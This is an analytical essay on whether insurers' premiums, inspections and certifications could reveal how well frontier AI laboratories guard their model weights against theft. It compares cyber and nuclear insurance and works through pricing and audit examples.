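American insurers file rate schedules with state regulators, showing how they calculate each customer's premium. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined these filings to see whether insurers could distinguish one client's risk from another's. It found that the pricing varied widely in sophistication, according to the abstract that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017). Many policies used a flat rate based on expected losses. Others adjusted the price for the customer's revenue or assets, its industry, and the policy's limit and deductible. Only the more sophisticated ones also used information about security controls, which insurers collected through questionnaires.

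A company's revenue and industry are reasonable guides to how much a break-in would cost and how attractive a target the company is, but they are almost no help in judging how hard it is to break into. The study was done when American cyber premiums were about $2 billion a year, so insurers may use better formulas now. A filed schedule also shows how an insurer calculates a price, but not whether the calculation predicts claims.

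The questionnaires can miss poor security even when companies answer honestly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, describe forms with dozens of questions about encryption, software updates, incident response plans, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. At a laboratory, one such account with access to the weights could expose them even if thousands of other accounts are protected.

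An insurer can also scan a customer's internet-facing systems for out-of-date software or login pages that anyone can reach. Security-rating companies turn such findings into scores. A scan is more current than a form and harder for the customer to misreport, but it doesn't cover systems inside the network.

| Method | What it measures | What it could miss at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, industry and policy limit | The likely size of a claim | Almost everything about security |
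| Questionnaire | The controls a customer says it has | Gaps in how the customer set them up |
| Outside scan | Systems visible from the internet | Dishonest employees and internal access to the weights |

### Do the controls predict claims?

To give a fair discount for a security control, an insurer needs to know how much the control reduces claims. Many figures that look like evidence do not measure this. For example, Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security products. In that study, 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems.

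The two percentages alone don't show how much access controls reduce risk, because they leave out how many of the companies without a breach also lacked controls. If 97% of those companies had no controls, the breach rate was 13% with or without controls, so the controls made no difference. If only half of them had no controls, the breach rate was about 22% without controls and 0.9% with them, a 25-fold reduction.

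A large insurer could measure a security control's effect better using its own claims. Suppose it has 10,000 similar customers, half of whom use multi-factor authentication, and the control cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. The insurer would expect 100 claims from the half without it and 50 from the half with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Unverified answers would distort that result. If a third of the customers who reported the control had left gaps that made it useless, the half of customers reporting it would produce about 67 claims. The insurer would conclude that the control reduces claims by a third when it halves them. The insurer may also overestimate the benefit of multi-factor authentication, because companies that adopt one precaution usually adopt others, and it may credit multi-factor authentication with the benefit of all of them. To separate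 these effects, the insurer would have to record which controls each customer actually had and how each intruder got in.

### Why cyber insurers learned so little

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and insurers hoped that insurers would use their claims data to identify the best security tools and reward customers who adopted them, as fire insurers reward customers who install sprinklers. Insurers also renew policies every year, so they could update their requirements faster than a regulator could.

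The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never learned enough to measure safety well. Companies did not have to report most incidents, and attackers changed their methods whenever defences improved. The surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry instead of doing detailed technical assessments, so customers had little financial reason to improve their security.

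Lawsuits made the shortage of information worse. In American courts, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, but legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. Sharing a report may forfeit that protection, so after a break-in, a company's lawyers have a reason to control the investigation and limit who sees its findings. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data because plaintiffs could obtain it and use it against the policyholder.

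The insurer has its own interest in keeping such a report out of court, because it pays the damages if the plaintiffs win. According to a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, slightly more than the $990,000 they spent on detection and investigation. An insurer can therefore pay for an investigation under a policy like Chubb's and learn little about how to prevent the next break-in. The conflict would be severe after a theft of weights. If a report showed that the laboratory had ignored a known weakness, insurers would need it to price the risk at other laboratories, and victims would need it to prove negligence.

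Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability insurance will do little to make AI safer and that governments should require incident reports, audits and tests. They note that Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington. Their account of pricing is somewhat bleaker than the study of policy filings, which found that some insurers did take security controls into account. They also say more about prices than about insurers' other option, refusing customers who lack a basic precaution.

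### Did insurers spread good practice anyway?

Multi-factor authentication is the usual example. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' nervousness about cyber risk in the 2010s helped make it standard. That is plausible, since a company that cannot buy cover without it has a strong reason to install it, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it.

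It is harder to say how much of the change insurers caused. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) says that insurers gave better security advice as they saw more incidents, but that regulators also became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. The attacks must also have persuaded many companies to improve their security. To isolate the insurers' effect, a researcher would have to compare companies that faced certain insurance conditions with similar companies that did not.

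Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), is more favourable to insurers. It studies nuclear power, pollution and cybersecurity in health care, and includes a database of more than 5,600 breaches at health care organizations between 2005 and 2021. It concludes that insurance "can improve the safety posture" of companies working with new technologies. Few sceptics would dispute this, and the finding does not establish how often insurance has that effect.

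Setting a minimum requirement also takes much less knowledge than setting an accurate price. An insurer can require every customer to use multi-factor authentication without knowing which of two compliant customers is safer. Such requirements help most with companies that neglect basic security. A laboratory trying to keep out foreign intelligence services presumably meets them already, so its insurer would need to judge much less common defences.

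Cyber insurers never built a good way to check even common security controls. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the cyber market matured over about 20 years without an infrastructure for verifying customers' controls. CSIS says AI insurers have the same problem, because they can't see whether the controls a customer claims to have really exist. Even a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by LawAI, written by someone who works for an AI insurance company, leaves open whether outside verification will turn into box-ticking.

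### How nuclear insurers inspect plants

Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of insurers that pool their money to cover nuclear plants, is the only pool that sells nuclear liability insurance in the United States, according to the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says that its inspections serve to reduce the insurers' risk and to gather information for underwriting and rating. ANI's engineers also recommend changes that would make an accident less likely or less costly, and they help investigate claims.

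The engineers also examine plants before they are built. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a broker interviewing ANI's director of specialty risk engineering says that insurers' engineering reviews help determine whether new projects go ahead. Brokers earn money from such projects, but the claim is plausible because the industry needs insurance to operate.

ANI uses its inspections to calculate an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. Trout, drawing on Gudgel's dissertation, reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own monitoring body. INPO usually keeps the index private. Trout gives no figure for the strength of either correlation.

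The agreement suggests that insurers' engineers notice many of the same problems as other experts. But the three assessments are not fully independent, because ANI keeps in close contact with both organizations to avoid duplicating their work. A record of predicting accidents would be stronger evidence than agreement among inspectors, but serious accidents are too rare to provide one for individual plants.

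Safety may also have had a smaller effect on premiums than the inspections imply. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, report that ANI's liability premiums that year ranged from about $273,000 to $750,000 per reactor. They cite a 1974 account that attributes most of the variation to the reactor's size, the number of people living nearby, and the value of nearby property. Those factors affect how much an accident would cost, not how likely it is. At least at that time, nuclear premiums, like cyber premiums based on revenue, varied mostly with factors other than the customer's safety.

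Plant owners also inspect one another indirectly, through a mutual insurer they own. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers their property and the cost of long outages. According to AM Best, it has a specialized loss-prevention department that uses both staff and contract engineers. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member up to ten times that member's annual premium. It has never done so, but the possibility gives every owner a financial reason to want strict inspections of the others' plants.

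### Did nuclear premiums predict accidents better than the government?

Trout's most striking evidence for insurers' foresight comes from the same 1981 study. He says that premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Rasmussen report, a 1975 government-commissioned study, had estimated one per 20,000. Trout argues that later accident data proved the insurers more accurate.

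Chernick and colleagues were not trying to settle that question. The NRC had asked them whether utilities could form a pool to pay for dismantling reactors, and they needed to estimate how often an accident would force an owner to dismantle one. They worked backwards from the prices of existing policies:

**P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)**

Here P is the yearly probability of a major accident, R is the premium, and F is the share of expected losses that comes from major accidents. N is the share of the premium spent on expenses, and S is what the insurer would pay for a major accident. A adjusts for everything else, including investment income, refunds, and any charge for bearing risk.

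ANI's average liability premium was $380,000. With F at 99%, N at 30%, S at $73 million and A at 1, the formula gives about 0.36% a year, or one accident in 277 reactor-years. Raising the payout, S, to $92.5 million gives about one in 350. After adjusting A and making similar calculations for property insurance, Chernick and colleagues settled on about one in 400 for the commercial policies, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750. Their range for one mutual insurer was wider, from one in 277 to one in 2,173, because it could refund premiums in good years or demand more money after an accident, so its initial premiums were little guide to the risk it expected.

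The first problem with Trout's comparison is that the insurers' figure covers accidents that lead to very large claims, while the Rasmussen figure covers core melts. The Rasmussen report assumed that major damage to a plant was much more likely than a core melt, and predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. Some of the 50-fold gap therefore comes from comparing a broader category with a narrower one.

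The estimate also depends on the charge for bearing risk. Chernick and colleagues assumed that this charge was zero or already included in expenses, so that 70% of an ANI premium went towards expected losses. They had some grounds for this, because the most ANI could lose in one accident was $460 million, foreign reinsurers would pay half of that, and the rest was only about 4% of the 1980 profits of the insurers they examined. But they admitted that they could not determine the size of any risk charge. The next table shows how their estimate changes if less than 70% of the premium was for expected losses.

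| Share of the premium for expected losses | Implied frequency of a major accident |
|---|---|
| 70%, as the 1981 study assumed | 1 in 400 reactor-years |
| 33% | 1 in 840 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1.4% | 1 in 20,000 |

The second row matches the hypothetical theft policy, in which insurers charge $18 million for an expected loss of $6 million. A risk charge could therefore easily mean the correct estimate is half the study's. It could hardly explain the whole gap, because that would require insurers to have charged about 70 times their expected losses.

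The case for foresight is weaker still because the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania wrecked a reactor. By then, American reactors of the standard type had run for 517 reactor-years with one accident that met the study's definition. Simply dividing one accident by 517 reactor-years gives a rate close to the insurers' figure. Chernick and colleagues also used the losses from Three Mile Island to estimate F, so the accident entered their calculation twice.

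A price from before the Three Mile Island accident is a fairer test. In 1973, Denenberg estimated from liability premiums that the probability of an accident was one in 1,700 per reactor-year. He used the price of the last million dollars of cover and allowed 42% for expenses. Chernick and colleagues doubted this method because plant owners had to buy the full amount of cover, so the price of the last layer might not reflect the risk. Taken at face value, Denenberg's estimate gives a 26% chance of at least one accident in 517 reactor-years, while one in 20,000 gives less than 3%. Three Mile Island would therefore have been somewhat surprising under his estimate, but far more so under the lower one.

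### What the later evidence shows

For the later check, Trout cites a 1992 NRC study that Taylor (1992) sent to the agency's chairman in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*. The study estimated how close past equipment failures and mistakes had come to causing core damage, and found that the danger had fallen substantially since the 1970s. But it described the absolute probabilities as very uncertain and did not compare them with insurance premiums. It therefore supports the claim that the danger fell much better than it supports the one-in-400 figure.

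The NRC (1982) told its licensing boards that an earlier study of precursors had estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, or between one per 590 and one per 220 reactor-years. The insurers' figure falls inside that range. But the two figures agree partly because both rely on Three Mile Island, one of three events that made major contributions to the study's estimate.

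INPO objected that the study had overestimated the frequency by a factor of thirty, which would make it between about one in 6,700 and one in 18,000. According to a letter from the NRC (1983), INPO reached its lower figure partly by assuming that repairs made after past accidents had reduced the risk. It also counted reactors' operating time into 1982 without adding the precursors from 1979 to 1982. INPO belongs to the industry and had an interest in a low number, but later evidence supports its point about repairs. New rules made one emergency cooling system between 5 and 100 times more reliable, according to Taylor's memo.

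No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1981, so a constant rate of one accident per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten, with less than a 0.01% chance of none. If the insurers' 1981 prices implied that rate, they reflected the risk of 1970s reactors fairly well but overestimated the risk in the decades that followed. The error did little damage, partly because ANI returned unused money to its liability customers after ten years.

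The evidence supports a more modest version of Trout's example. Nuclear insurers probably took accidents more seriously than the best-known official study did, but they had not charged enough to pay for Three Mile Island. Chernick and colleagues report that ANI collected $242 million in property premiums from 1957 to 1979 and spent $40 million of that on expenses, while Three Mile Island alone was expected to cost $300 million in property claims. The premiums left after expenses would have covered about two thirds of that loss, before counting investment income or other claims. A single accident can't show that the earlier prices were too low on average, but it doesn't suggest that they were right either. The evidence that insurers could rank individual plants rests on the engineering rating factor.

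### What made nuclear plants easier to judge

Premium size explains much of the difference in how closely cyber and nuclear insurers examined safety. The average primary cyber policy in the United States costs $2,287 a year, so an inspection costing, say, $50,000 would equal more than 20 years of premiums. In 1981, liability and property premiums for a typical reactor totaled $1.4 million to $2.1 million, so the same inspection would have cost only 2% to 4% of that. Cyber insurers also sell much larger policies, but they built their methods for a market of millions of small ones. A frontier laboratory would be more like a reactor, because if its theft policy had a premium of $18 million, the inspection would cost less than 0.3% of it.

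Competition also discouraged cyber insurers from investigating. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers in a fast-growing market to avoid spending heavily on technical assessments. If an insurer pays for a thorough assessment, the customer may take the results to a cheaper rival or choose an insurer that asks fewer questions. ANI has no rival pool for liability cover, so a plant owner can't avoid its inspections by changing insurer.

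Nuclear insurers also had better information from third parties than cyber insurers did. The NRC inspected the same plants and required reports of failures, while INPO analysed emergency shutdowns and shared the lessons. Cyber insurers had to rely largely on their own customers, whose lawyers had good reasons to disclose as little as possible. Inspections of AI laboratories could be as thorough as those of nuclear plants only if the laboratories let outsiders see how they guard their model weights and shared what they learned from break-ins.

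The last difference would be much harder to remove. Reactors of the 1970s and 1980s changed slowly, and a repair that worked at one plant usually worked at others. Thieves respond to a repair by looking for another way in, so even a thorough inspection of a laboratory would go out of date much sooner than one of a reactor.

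## What would an insurance price reveal about a developer's security?

Regulators, investors and the public would not see what an insurer found in a thorough inspection of a frontier laboratory's security, but they might learn something from the policy that followed. According to Hindustan Times, insurers already offer specialist policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure nervous regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and will cover it. How much a policy should reassure them depends on which of its terms they can see and what else could explain those terms.

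### What each term might show

| Term | What it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The insurer's estimate of the chance of theft | The limit, the wording or the state of the market |
| Limit | How much the insurer will risk on this laboratory | The insurer's size, or how much cover the laboratory wanted |
| Deductible | The laboratory's confidence in its own defences | Overconfidence |
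| Exclusions | Causes of loss the insurer thinks it can't judge | A standard form that every customer gets |
| Conditions | Weaknesses the insurer wants the laboratory to repair | The same standard form |
| Refusal | Security too poor to insure | Fear of correlated losses, or a lack of reinsurance |
| Underwriter's report | Detailed findings about the laboratory's defences | Reliance on the laboratory's own answers |

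A laboratory's choice of deductible can reveal how likely it thinks a theft is. Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $300 million after any theft, and a version with a $100 million deductible that costs $2 million a year less. A laboratory with a 1% yearly chance of theft gives up $1 million a year in expected payments by choosing the cheaper version, so it saves $1 million a year on average. A laboratory with a 4% chance would give up $4 million and should keep the full cover. Economists call this screening. It fails if the higher-risk laboratory wrongly believes that it is secure.

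A refusal is evidence about a laboratory's security only if the insurer covers similar laboratories. An insurer that refuses them all probably wants to avoid the risk in general. If it covers four laboratories but turns down a fifth that asked for the same terms, poor security becomes a more likely reason. Outsiders might never learn that the insurer was unwilling, though, because a broker can approach it informally and withdraw before it formally refuses.

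The underwriter's report would be the most useful item on the list, but it is also the one a laboratory has most reason to keep secret, because a thief could use it to find weaknesses in the laboratory's security.

### What goes into the price

The next table starts from the earlier $18 million premium for a policy that paid $300 million after any theft, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss | Expenses | Capital | Premium |
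|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: 2% chance of theft | $6m | $2m | $10m | $18m |
| Security: the chance falls to 1% | $3m | $2m | $10m | $15m |
| Size: a bigger laboratory buys a $600 million limit | $12m | $2m | $20m | $34m |
| Scope: the policy excludes thefts by states | $1.2m | $2m | $10m | $13.2m |
| Capital: insurers hold $220 million instead of $100 million | $6m | $2m | $22m | $30m |
| Market cycle: investors accept a 5% return instead of 10% | $6m | $2m | $5m | $13m |

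Every row except the second describes an equally secure laboratory, yet the premiums in those rows range from $13 million to $34 million. Halving the chance of theft lowers the premium by $3 million, which is less than the laboratory would save by buying the same policy in a year when investors were competing to supply capital.

Together, these differences can make a less secure laboratory's premium lower than a more secure one's. A laboratory with a 4% chance of theft might pay $9.4 million for a policy that excludes theft by states, bought in a year when capital is cheap. One with a 1% chance might pay $27 million, nearly three times as much, for full cover from insurers that had already covered its competitors and needed more capital.

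Actual discounts for good security are modest by comparison. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off the premium for customers with excellent security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. A 25% discount on the $18 million policy would be $4.5 million, less than the difference the market cycle makes in the table.

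An outsider who knew the price, the limit and the exact wording of a policy could at least work out a ceiling on the insurer's estimate of the chance of theft. An insurer that charges $18 million to pay $300 million after any theft loses money on average if the chance of theft is above 6%. Unless it has deliberately underpriced the policy to win the customer, it must believe the chance is lower. That would rule out a very poorly defended laboratory, but it would not distinguish a 1% chance from a 4% one.

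### Why confidential premiums tell the public nothing

Laboratories and their insurers don't normally publish premiums, so outsiders usually can't use them to judge a laboratory's security. Not publishing a premium isn't a sign of poor security, because a laboratory with a low premium may keep it private for the same reasons as one with a high premium.

Knowing only that a laboratory has insurance could be slightly informative. Suppose half of all laboratories have strong security, and insurers refuse half of the weak laboratories but only a tenth of the strong ones. Learning that a laboratory is insured would then raise the probability that its security is strong from 50% to 64%. If insurers will sell a small policy to any laboratory that pays enough, learning that a laboratory is insured would not change that probability.

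Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) observe in *AI Governance through Markets* that companies usually make audit and certification results public, which gives them a reason to improve before customers and investors see the results. A private premium, by contrast, can influence only those who know it, chiefly the laboratory's own executives. Trout and colleagues want regulators to collect figures on AI insurance, such as the number of policies, total premiums and loss ratios. These aggregate figures would help insurers follow the market, but they would not show which laboratory was the safest.

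### How far should an assessment change anyone's mind?

Suppose an insurer publishes its verdict on whether a laboratory is strong, with a 1% yearly chance of theft, or weak, with a 4% chance. An outsider initially thinks the two are equally likely, and the insurer judges both kinds correctly 70% of the time. Out of 100 strong laboratories and 100 weak ones, the insurer would call 70 of the strong ones and 30 of the weak ones strong. A "strong" verdict would therefore be right 70% of the time, and should raise the outsider's belief that the laboratory is strong from 50% to only 70%. If the insurer were right 90% of the time, the same verdict would raise it to 90%.

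The next table shows what each level of accuracy would do to the expected yearly payment under the $300 million theft policy.

| Insurer's accuracy | Chance that "strong" is right | Expected payment after "strong" | Expected payment after "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assessment | 50% | $7.5m | $7.5m |
| 70% | 70% | $5.7m | $9.3m |
| 90% | 90% | $3.9m | $11.1m |
| 100% | 100% | $3m | $12m |

An insurer that assesses security inaccurately will charge two laboratories prices that are closer together than their risks justify, so a small difference in price may mean either that the laboratories are similarly secure or that the insurer can't tell them apart.

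The share of laboratories with weak security matters as much as the insurer's accuracy. If four laboratories in five were weak, an insurer that was right 90% of the time would be correct in only 69% of the cases where it rated a laboratory "strong". At 70% accuracy, it would be correct in 37% of those cases, so a laboratory rated "strong" would still probably be weak.

Even the less accurate assessment is better evidence than a clean record. Ten years without a theft would raise the outsider's belief that a laboratory has strong security from 50% to only 58%, because a laboratory with weak security would go that long without a theft about two thirds of the time.

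Nobody has measured how accurately insurers judge frontier laboratories, and the evidence from cyber insurance gives little reason to assume 90% accuracy. Trout and colleagues suspect that underwriters are too lenient. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the surveys asked different people, and a company can manage a risk adequately without a mature system, so the gap is at most weak evidence of leniency.

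A second insurer's assessment helps if it is independent of the first. If a laboratory initially seemed 50% likely to have strong security, and two independent insurers that were each right 70% of the time both judged its security strong, that probability would rise to 84%. If both insurers relied on the same questionnaire, the second assessment would add almost nothing.

### Why the insurer may not investigate

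An insurer will pay for an accurate assessment only if the result is worth more to it than the assessment costs. Suppose the policy excludes thefts by states, which account for 80% of the risk, and the average covered loss is $62.5 million, as under the ordinary wording described earlier. The expected yearly claims are then:

**Strong laboratory: 1% × 20% × $62.5 million = $125,000**

**Weak laboratory: 4% × 20% × $62.5 million = $500,000**

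The difference in claims is $375,000 a year. A realistic imitation of an OC3 attack, the kind a criminal gang might mount, could cost $1 million, which is more than two and a half years of that difference.

The test would be worth even less than $375,000 to the insurer. Without a test, the insurer could base its price on the average of the two figures, $312,500. A test that was right 90% of the time would raise or lower that estimate by $150,000. The insurer could avoid most of the risk of undercharging by treating every laboratory as weak, and a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice the extra cost.

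Splitting the cover among several insurers weakens the incentive further. In the hypothetical laboratory's tower of six $50 million policies, the bottom insurer pays the response costs after every covered theft, so it bears $300,000 of the yearly difference, while each of the other five bears only $15,000. Those five would sensibly rely on the bottom insurer's findings.

The insurer of the bottom layer could afford a $50,000 inspection, which might catch basic failings such as accounts without two-factor authentication. But because the policy excludes attacks by states, a laboratory that spent hundreds of millions of dollars moving from SL3 to SL5 might see almost no change in its premium.

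### A standard policy with a published price

Prices would be easier to compare if every laboratory published what it paid for an identical layer of insurance, perhaps with a $100 million limit and the same deductible, wording and start date. That would remove most of the effects of size, scope and the market cycle. Some differences would remain, because thieves might want one laboratory's model more than another's, and an insurer might charge the fifth laboratory more than the first.

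The laboratories paying the premiums could also distort them. An insurer might agree to a misleadingly low price on the published policy and recover the money on a private one. The broker Aon describes AI data centres as "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", Hindustan Times reports, so an insurer might also accept a loss of a few million dollars on theft cover to win a laboratory's construction and property business. A captive insurer, owned by the laboratory itself, could set any price the laboratory liked. The scheme would therefore need an outside insurer that kept a substantial share of the risk and disclosed its other business with the laboratory.

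If prices were published, thieves could infer from a much higher premium at one laboratory that they should try there first. Publishing the prices a year late would reduce that danger but also make them less useful. Publication would not expose any technical secrets, and extortionists would learn nothing about a particular laboratory from a shared limit.

### Paying after any confirmed theft

The price of a standard layer would still reveal little if the policy used ordinary cyber wording. The insurer would have more reason to assess security if the policy instead paid a fixed $300 million whenever an investigator confirmed that someone had copied the weights, regardless of who did it. The difference in expected payouts between the strong and weak laboratories would then rise from $375,000 to $9 million a year. A test that was right 90% of the time would move the insurer's estimate by $3.6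 million, so the insurer could easily justify spending $1 million on it.

The laboratory would have to pay for this broader cover, and it may think the policy is worth less than the $18 million to $30 million a year estimated earlier. In return, nobody would have to prove that a state was responsible.

If a policy pays only for confirmed thefts, its price also depends on how well the laboratory detects them. A laboratory with a 1% annual chance of theft that would detect every theft has expected claims of $3 million a year. So does a laboratory with a 4% chance that would detect only a quarter of its thefts. The insurer would charge both the same, although the second is four times as likely to lose its weights. To prevent this, the insurer would have to require good records of who accessed the weight files and how much data left the network, and check that the laboratory kept them.

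The insurer and the laboratory would also have to define what counts as a copy, because a thief might take only part of a model, or a compressed version that works nearly as well. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point to the CrowdStrike outage as a case in which similar payment triggers did not match actual losses. A laboratory might be tempted to present an ambiguous intrusion as a complete theft to collect the money. The hypothetical laboratory would have little reason to arrange a real theft, because it would lose $5 billion and receive $300 million.

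When the thief is a state, secrecy may be the greatest obstacle. The best proof might be an intercepted message that an intelligence agency refuses to release. An investigator with a security clearance could confirm the theft without publishing the evidence, but only if the agency cooperated. The laboratory might also forgo a payment to keep the theft quiet, since confirming it would alert shareholders and potential plaintiffs.

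### Tests against RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, provide a measure of security that doesn't depend on any policy's wording. An insurer could refuse laboratories below SL2, charge a standard price at SL3 and give a discount at SL4. Independent testers would decide which level a laboratory had reached, so investors and regulators could use the result even if the laboratory bought no insurance.

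Testers paid by the laboratory would have a reason to please it. The six insurers in its tower could split the cost of a $1 million test, paying about $167,000 each, but under ordinary policy wording, five of them would have far less than that at stake.

A laboratory could game the test by offering its best-protected data centre and leaving out a research cluster that holds another copy of the weights, or by tightening its controls for the weeks of the test. Surprise visits and a list of every place that stores the weights would make this harder.

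A successful break-in is also stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose a laboratory is equally likely to be strong or weak, and testers never get into a strong one but get into a weak one 60% of the time. A successful break-in then proves that the laboratory is weak, while a failed one raises the chance that it is strong from 50% to only 71%, because testers also fail 40% of the time against weak laboratories.

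The higher levels are much harder to test, because no insurer will pay for a realistic imitation of an OC4 or OC5 attack. Testers would have to examine the design of the defences and try a few of the most important attack methods. Government agencies could run better tests, since they know how other states attack. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of models' capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Governments could also share scores from tests of a laboratory's defences, but outsiders would have to take the scores on trust.

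Testers could not publish the weaknesses they found until the laboratory had repaired them, and perhaps not even then. They could instead publish only the security level, but a public rating of SL2 would still invite attacks, so laboratories might announce only good results. Once most of them had announced SL3, both readers and thieves would assume that a laboratory that had announced nothing had failed to reach it.

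### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) develops AIUC-1, a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents that businesses deploy. Underwriters can use it when deciding whom to insure. Trout and colleagues explain that a company has to reach set scores in quarterly tests, while the other three standards in their comparison have no required scores. AIUC also revises AIUC-1 every quarter.

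AIUC-1 does not include controls for the companies that supply the underlying models or cloud services. A laboratory could therefore earn a certificate for a customer-service agent without showing how well it guards its weights. STAR for AI, a Cloud Security Alliance standard, is more relevant because it concentrates on cybersecurity across the AI supply chain. It requires reliability tests but, unlike AIUC-1, sets no minimum result.

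The same mismatch affects other tests that AI insurers use. Underwriters often use simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit of the technology.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to underwriters, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and concluded that no standard cybersecurity control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. A model can fabricate a legal citation, for example, without any intruder being involved. Weight theft usually requires an intruder or a dishonest employee, so ordinary security controls remain relevant to it. An insurer that wanted to cover both a laboratory's agents and its weights would need a separate assessment for each.

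AIUC-1's method could still suit weight security. Testers could run a set of attacks every quarter, give the laboratory time to fix the weaknesses they found, and test again before the insurer set its final price. Changing the tests often would make them harder to prepare for. The company seeking the certificate would normally pay for the testing. The certificate could be public, while only underwriters received the detailed results.

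Trout and colleagues note that a lapsed or misrepresented certificate under ISO 27001, an established information security standard, can also lead to a dispute over cover. That gives a laboratory a reason to stay certified, but also to hide a lapse from its insurer.

### When honest records endanger the claim

All these remedies depend on what the laboratory tells its assessors. A frank internal report could cost it money later, as David Sacks implied when he suggested that insurers might use safety reports to deny cover to directors. Suppose an engineer warns in writing that 200 employees can copy the weights, and executives postpone fixing the problem. If one of those employees steals the weights, the insurer could argue that the company knew of the weakness and hid it when applying for cover.

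Answers on an insurance application can also put coverage at risk. Underwriters now request evaluation results and other governance records. If the policy incorporates the answers, the insurer may treat them as warranties, meaning promises whose breach lets it refuse to pay. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps policyholders recover money from insurers, recommends policy wording under which only a knowing and important misstatement counts. He says such a misstatement should affect coverage only for the people responsible, or for the company if named executives knew, and should never cancel the whole policy.

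Halbreich also points out that a risk manager can more easily vouch for which rules a company has than for whether employees follow them. A laboratory that limited its answers to which rules it has would protect its claim, but its insurer would learn less about how the laboratory actually works.

The insurer could instead agree not to use a report against the laboratory if the laboratory shared it promptly and fixed the problem by an agreed date. Engineers could then write honestly, and the insurer could still contest a claim from a laboratory that hid a known weakness. The agreement would not stop victims from demanding the same report in a lawsuit.

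The US government has started to consider a similar trade. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed official, that in November 2026 officials from the White House's AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report incidents. That advice applies only to action by regulators, so an insurer could still deny a claim and a victim could still sue.

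### Would a direct audit be better?

If outsiders want only information about a laboratory's security, insurance is an expensive way to get it. The hypothetical laboratory would pay $18 million a year for the theft policy and receive an average of $6 million a year in claims. The other $12 million could pay for twelve of the $1 million tests each year.

A direct audit can also examine defences against states, even if no insurer will pay for theft by a state, and how the laboratory would limit the harm from a stolen model. Auditors can publish a conclusion about security alone, whereas a premium also reflects the insurer's cost of capital.

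The White House accord of September 2026 already favours audits. Its signatories, including the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, accept that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. But the accord names no auditors and sets no technical standards for their tests, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* observes. It also has no legal force, although its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify" the recommendations later, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (2026). David Robinson, who recently left a senior job on OpenAI's safety team, called the arrangement "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

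Advocates of insurance, including Weil, reply that auditors have too little to lose from a wrong assessment. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in Britain alone, few if any of them accredited by the national body, and argue that insurers would hire the competent ones. This argument is sound for a policy that pays $300 million after any theft, but much weaker for one that excludes theft by states, because mistaking a weak laboratory for a strong one then costs insurers an average of $375,000 a year.

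A contract could also penalize the auditor after a theft, without any insurance. Having to repay a $1 million fee would not be enough, because wrongly passing a weak laboratory would then cost the auditor only $30,000 more a year on average. The penalty would have to be many times the fee, and few auditing firms could afford that unless they bought insurance themselves.

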